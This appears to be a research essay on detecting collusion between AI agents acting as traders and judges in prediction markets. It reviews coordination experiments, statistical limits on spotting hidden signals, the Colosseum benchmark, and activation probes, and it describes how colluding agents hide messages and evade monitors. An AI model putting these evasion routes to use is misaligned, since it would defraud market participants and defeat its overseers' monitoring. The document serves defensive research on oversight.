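A trader that wants a favour from a judge only has to convey which outcome it has bet on. That takes one bit in a Yes/No market and about 4.3 bits in a Delphi market with the maximum of 20 outcomes. A hidden channel too slow for discussing a plan would still be fast enough for this.

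The judge may not need a message to learn which side the trader has bet on. This is an inference from how the markets work, and no one has measured it. Trades on a blockchain are public, so a judge with web access could look up the trader's wallet and see the position. A judge that sees only prices could notice a large, late purchase of the cheap side. In both cases the bet itself is the signal, so a monitor could read every message between the two agents and find nothing.

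A judge that knows the bettor's position still needs a reason to help the bettor, such as an owner who controls both agents. But an operator worried about hidden messages should probably start by hiding prices and positions from the judge, which is easier than searching prose for signals.

### Matching choices without communicating

Two agents may make the same choice even if they can't talk or see each other's positions. UMA relies on this when it expects voters to converge on the truth. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with more than 20 models, using questions that researchers had previously asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

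One question has five options: win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. In the "pick" version, the model chooses one. In the "coordinate" version, it has an unseen partner, and both score only if they choose the same option. To measure agreement, the researchers multiply the chance that two randomly drawn answers match by the number of options. With five options, the result is about 1 if choices are random and 5 if they all match.

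| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam questions, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham questions, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

With five options, a score of 2.24 means two answers match 45% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. People matched far more often when they tried to. The models' scores rose by only 8% to 13%, because they already made similar choices without being asked to coordinate. A detector that treats agreement as evidence of collusion would therefore raise many false alarms.

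Each column of models combines two or three versions from one developer. Mixed groups matched less often. Models also missed some choices that people find obvious. On the prize question, most people chose money and scored 4.33, while a group of models scored 2.71. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in the list.

These questions have no true answer, so the scores don't show how often a trader and a judge would settle on the same false verdict. A Yes/No market has only one false answer, so the pair would instead have to agree on which markets to corrupt. Aharon and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

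### The limit on detecting a hidden signal

A monitor that can't decode a message can still check whether an agent's messages differ statistically from ordinary ones. The divergence D measures this difference in units called nats. Each ordinary message has a ratio, its probability under honest behaviour divided by its probability under signalling, and D is the average natural logarithm of that ratio across ordinary messages. If the two kinds of message are statistically identical, D is zero.

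Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses D to derive a limit that applies to every detector working from the same messages:

1. A detector flags some set of possible messages. Let V be the largest gap between the two kinds of message in the probability of falling into any one set.
2. The share of hidden messages that the detector flags can therefore exceed the share of ordinary messages that it flags by at most V.
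3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that V is at most √(D/2).

The share of hidden messages that the detector misses is one minus the share it flags, so

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(D/2).

At D = 0.02, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. Flagging messages at random gives a total of 1, so even the best detector barely improves on guessing. A detector that flags no more than 1% of ordinary messages catches at most 11% of the hidden ones.

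Suppose half of all ordinary messages have some feature, and 60% of an agent's messages have it when the agent is signalling. Then

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02.

A monitor that flags every message with the feature gets 50% false alarms and 40% misses, which add up to the minimum of 0.9.

More messages make the monitor's task much easier. If the messages are independent, their divergences add up, so 100 of them have a total D of about 2, and at that value the formula no longer sets any limit. The monitor can calculate the share of messages that have the feature and flag the agent if that share is closer to 60% than to 50%.

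| Messages from the agent | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 38% | 37% |
| 100 | 14% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A trader and a judge might never produce that many. If they need one signal per market and cheat in only ten valuable markets, the second row applies. The monitor also has to know which feature to count, and checking hundreds of features would produce more false alarms. Ghanem adds that a monitor has less evidence if it sees only some of the messages, and loses what it has collected if it starts afresh each session. Linking sessions by the agent's identity would help, but an owner can give an agent a new wallet.

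If D is exactly zero, a detector gains nothing from reading more messages. Motwani and colleagues describe theoretical schemes that achieve this by giving hidden messages the same distribution as ordinary ones. However, the trader still has to profit from a corrupt verdict, and that leaves evidence outside the text.

### Measuring the damage instead of the messages

Ghanem also proposes a detector for agents that use tools and belong to different organizations. It combines word patterns, timing, tool calls and the statistical link between what agents write and who benefits, with a target of one false alarm per 100 or per 1,000 honest cases. The paper's results tables contain only placeholder figures for future experiments, so the detector has not yet been shown to meet that target. Ghanem describes an earlier detector, *Audit the Whisper* (2025), that also looks for statistical links across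 repeated runs. Its tests covered a fixed family of hidden codes and agents without tools, so they are weak evidence of how well it would detect agents that change their code to avoid detection.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures what colluders gain and what the group loses. The agents share a task with a known scoring rule, such as dividing software jobs among a team. After all the agents have chosen, a program calculates each one's shortfall, which is how many more points it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The "coalition advantage" is the average shortfall of the other agents minus the average shortfall of the suspected colluders. If the other agents each fell 5 points short and two suspected colluders each fell 2 points short, the coalition advantage is 3.

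The main experiment gave two agents a private channel but no suggestion that they should collude. The researchers ran each of 19 models ten times with the channel and ten times without it. GPT-5.4 also read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Effect of the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion score of the messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
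| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The messages looked more collusive, but the pair didn't reliably gain anything, and models with more suspicious messages didn't tend to gain more. Some of the increase in the score may have come from ordinary teamwork. In one example from the private channel, an agent says which poster job it wants and suggests they avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of secrecy.

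When agents were told to maximize their joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. In a separate test with such instructions, another model read the private channel and reported any deals to the whole group. This reduced the pair's average advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4.

Nakamura and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and their method assumes that the investigator already knows which agents might be colluding. It also needs a known best outcome, which for a market would be the correct verdict.

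### Looking inside the model

A monitor might detect a plan hidden in agents' messages by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. *Detecting collusion through multi-agent interpretability*, a post about the work by Rose and colleagues, argues for probes because hidden messages can look like normal conversation to people and text monitors. In their tests, probes separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

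Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that such results can be misleading. They simulated 2,500 committee meetings in which three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, talked for four rounds and then voted. The evidence supported one of two options, and in some meetings, some members had secret instructions to push the other. They identified three pitfalls.

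**Successful collusion is easy to detect after the vote.** Earlier tests scored each meeting at that stage, when a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option ranks a meeting with successful collusion above an honest one 99% of the time. The rule detects nothing before the vote.

**The probe detects the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so.** In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused. A probe trained in the published way ranked a colluder above a refuser only 46% of the time, which is about chance. Another published method, which they rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

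**The public messages contain little evidence of collusion.** In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. This lack of evidence partly explains why probes look better than text monitors.

The next table shows the share of 1,000 collusion attempts that each monitor caught before the vote. Each monitor was allowed up to 19 false alarms across 1,900 other meetings, a rate of 1%.

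| Monitor | Reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that checks the votes | Votes | 0% |
| Probe trained in the published way | Activations | 6% |
| Classifier based on word counts | Public messages | 20% |
| Best LLM judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on the agents' own decisions | Activations | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | Activations | 86% |

The 86% overstates how well this probe detects collusion. The probe ranked colluders above refusers every time, but only 61% of the time after the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. It also flagged 59% of the meetings in which the instructed agents never acted on their instructions.

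The researchers first trained the decision probe only on agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to collude, and it caught 19% of attempts. Adding honest agents without a collusive instruction to the training data raised the detection rate to 45%. This probe comes closer to detecting the decision itself, but it would still be hard to use alone. If 20 of 10,000 markets had a corrupt judge, a detector with these error rates would find 9 of them and flag about 100 honest ones.

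False-alarm rates can also change between settings. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the 86% probe from committee meetings to code reviews without resetting its threshold, false alarms rose from 1% to 2.5%. They rose to 4% when the probe was moved from code reviews to committee meetings. The catch rate of a version of this probe fell from 87% to 55% when colluders knew about the monitor and were told to evade it.

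Probes may still be useful when nobody can see an agent's instructions. In another test, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents instead of stating it in their prompts. The 86% probe flagged every group with such agents, but also 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The decision probe raised no false alarms but found only 14% of the colluding groups.

Collusion that agents develop by themselves could be harder for a probe to find. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe, which looks inside the model, on recordings from a game by Shi and colleagues, and it did no better than chance. A simple word-count classifier applied to the agents' messages ranked colluding episodes above honest ones 89% of the time, because the agents discussed their arrangement openly. Of the detection tests here, this one is probably the closest to two AI judges trading favours, and Cahyono later used the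 same game to study agents that check each other's work.

In a market, a probe that reacts to instructions might also flag an honest judge that received a trader's offer and refused it. Traders could exploit this by sending offers to honest judges to get them removed.

### What each kind of record can reveal

| Record | Can reveal | Can miss | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Open offers and agreements | Well-hidden signals, and favours that need no message | The platform |
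| Behaviour | Verdicts that repeatedly help one side | The reason for the pattern | Anyone with the correct answers |
| Internal activity | A collusive instruction or goal | Whether the agent acts on it | Whoever runs the model |
| Financial records | Who gained, how much and when they bet | Bets from unlinked wallets | The exchange, or anyone if trades are public |

The approach in the third row can't be used on many of the judges described earlier. On Delphi, an operator could put a probe on a local model with public weights, but only the developer can access the internals of a cloud-hosted one.

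Only financial records show a stake directly. But they can't prove that a winning trader had the judge's help, and neither can the wallet links or the tests on prices and joint bids described earlier.

Combining records could reduce false alarms considerably. Suppose a probe catches 45% of corrupt markets and a financial test catches 50%, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are unrelated, flagging a market only when both raise an alarm would cut false alarms from about 100 to about one per 10,000 honest markets, but it would catch only four or five of the 20 corrupt ones. An operator might therefore withhold a payout when both raise an alarm and ask a person to review the evidence when only one does.

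None of these studies tested a detector on a trader and a judge or used financial records. Their agents voted in committees, reviewed code or divided up work, and nobody bet on the results. A direct test could give an LLM judge questions with known answers and let a trader bet on them. Some judges would have a secret reason to help the trader, others would refuse an offer to collude, and others would know the trader's position but have no reason to help. The detector would have to flag judges before they gave a verdict, and the results should include how many honest judges it flagged. In some runs, the judge should see the trader's position without receiving a message, because even a good monitor would fail there if it only read text.
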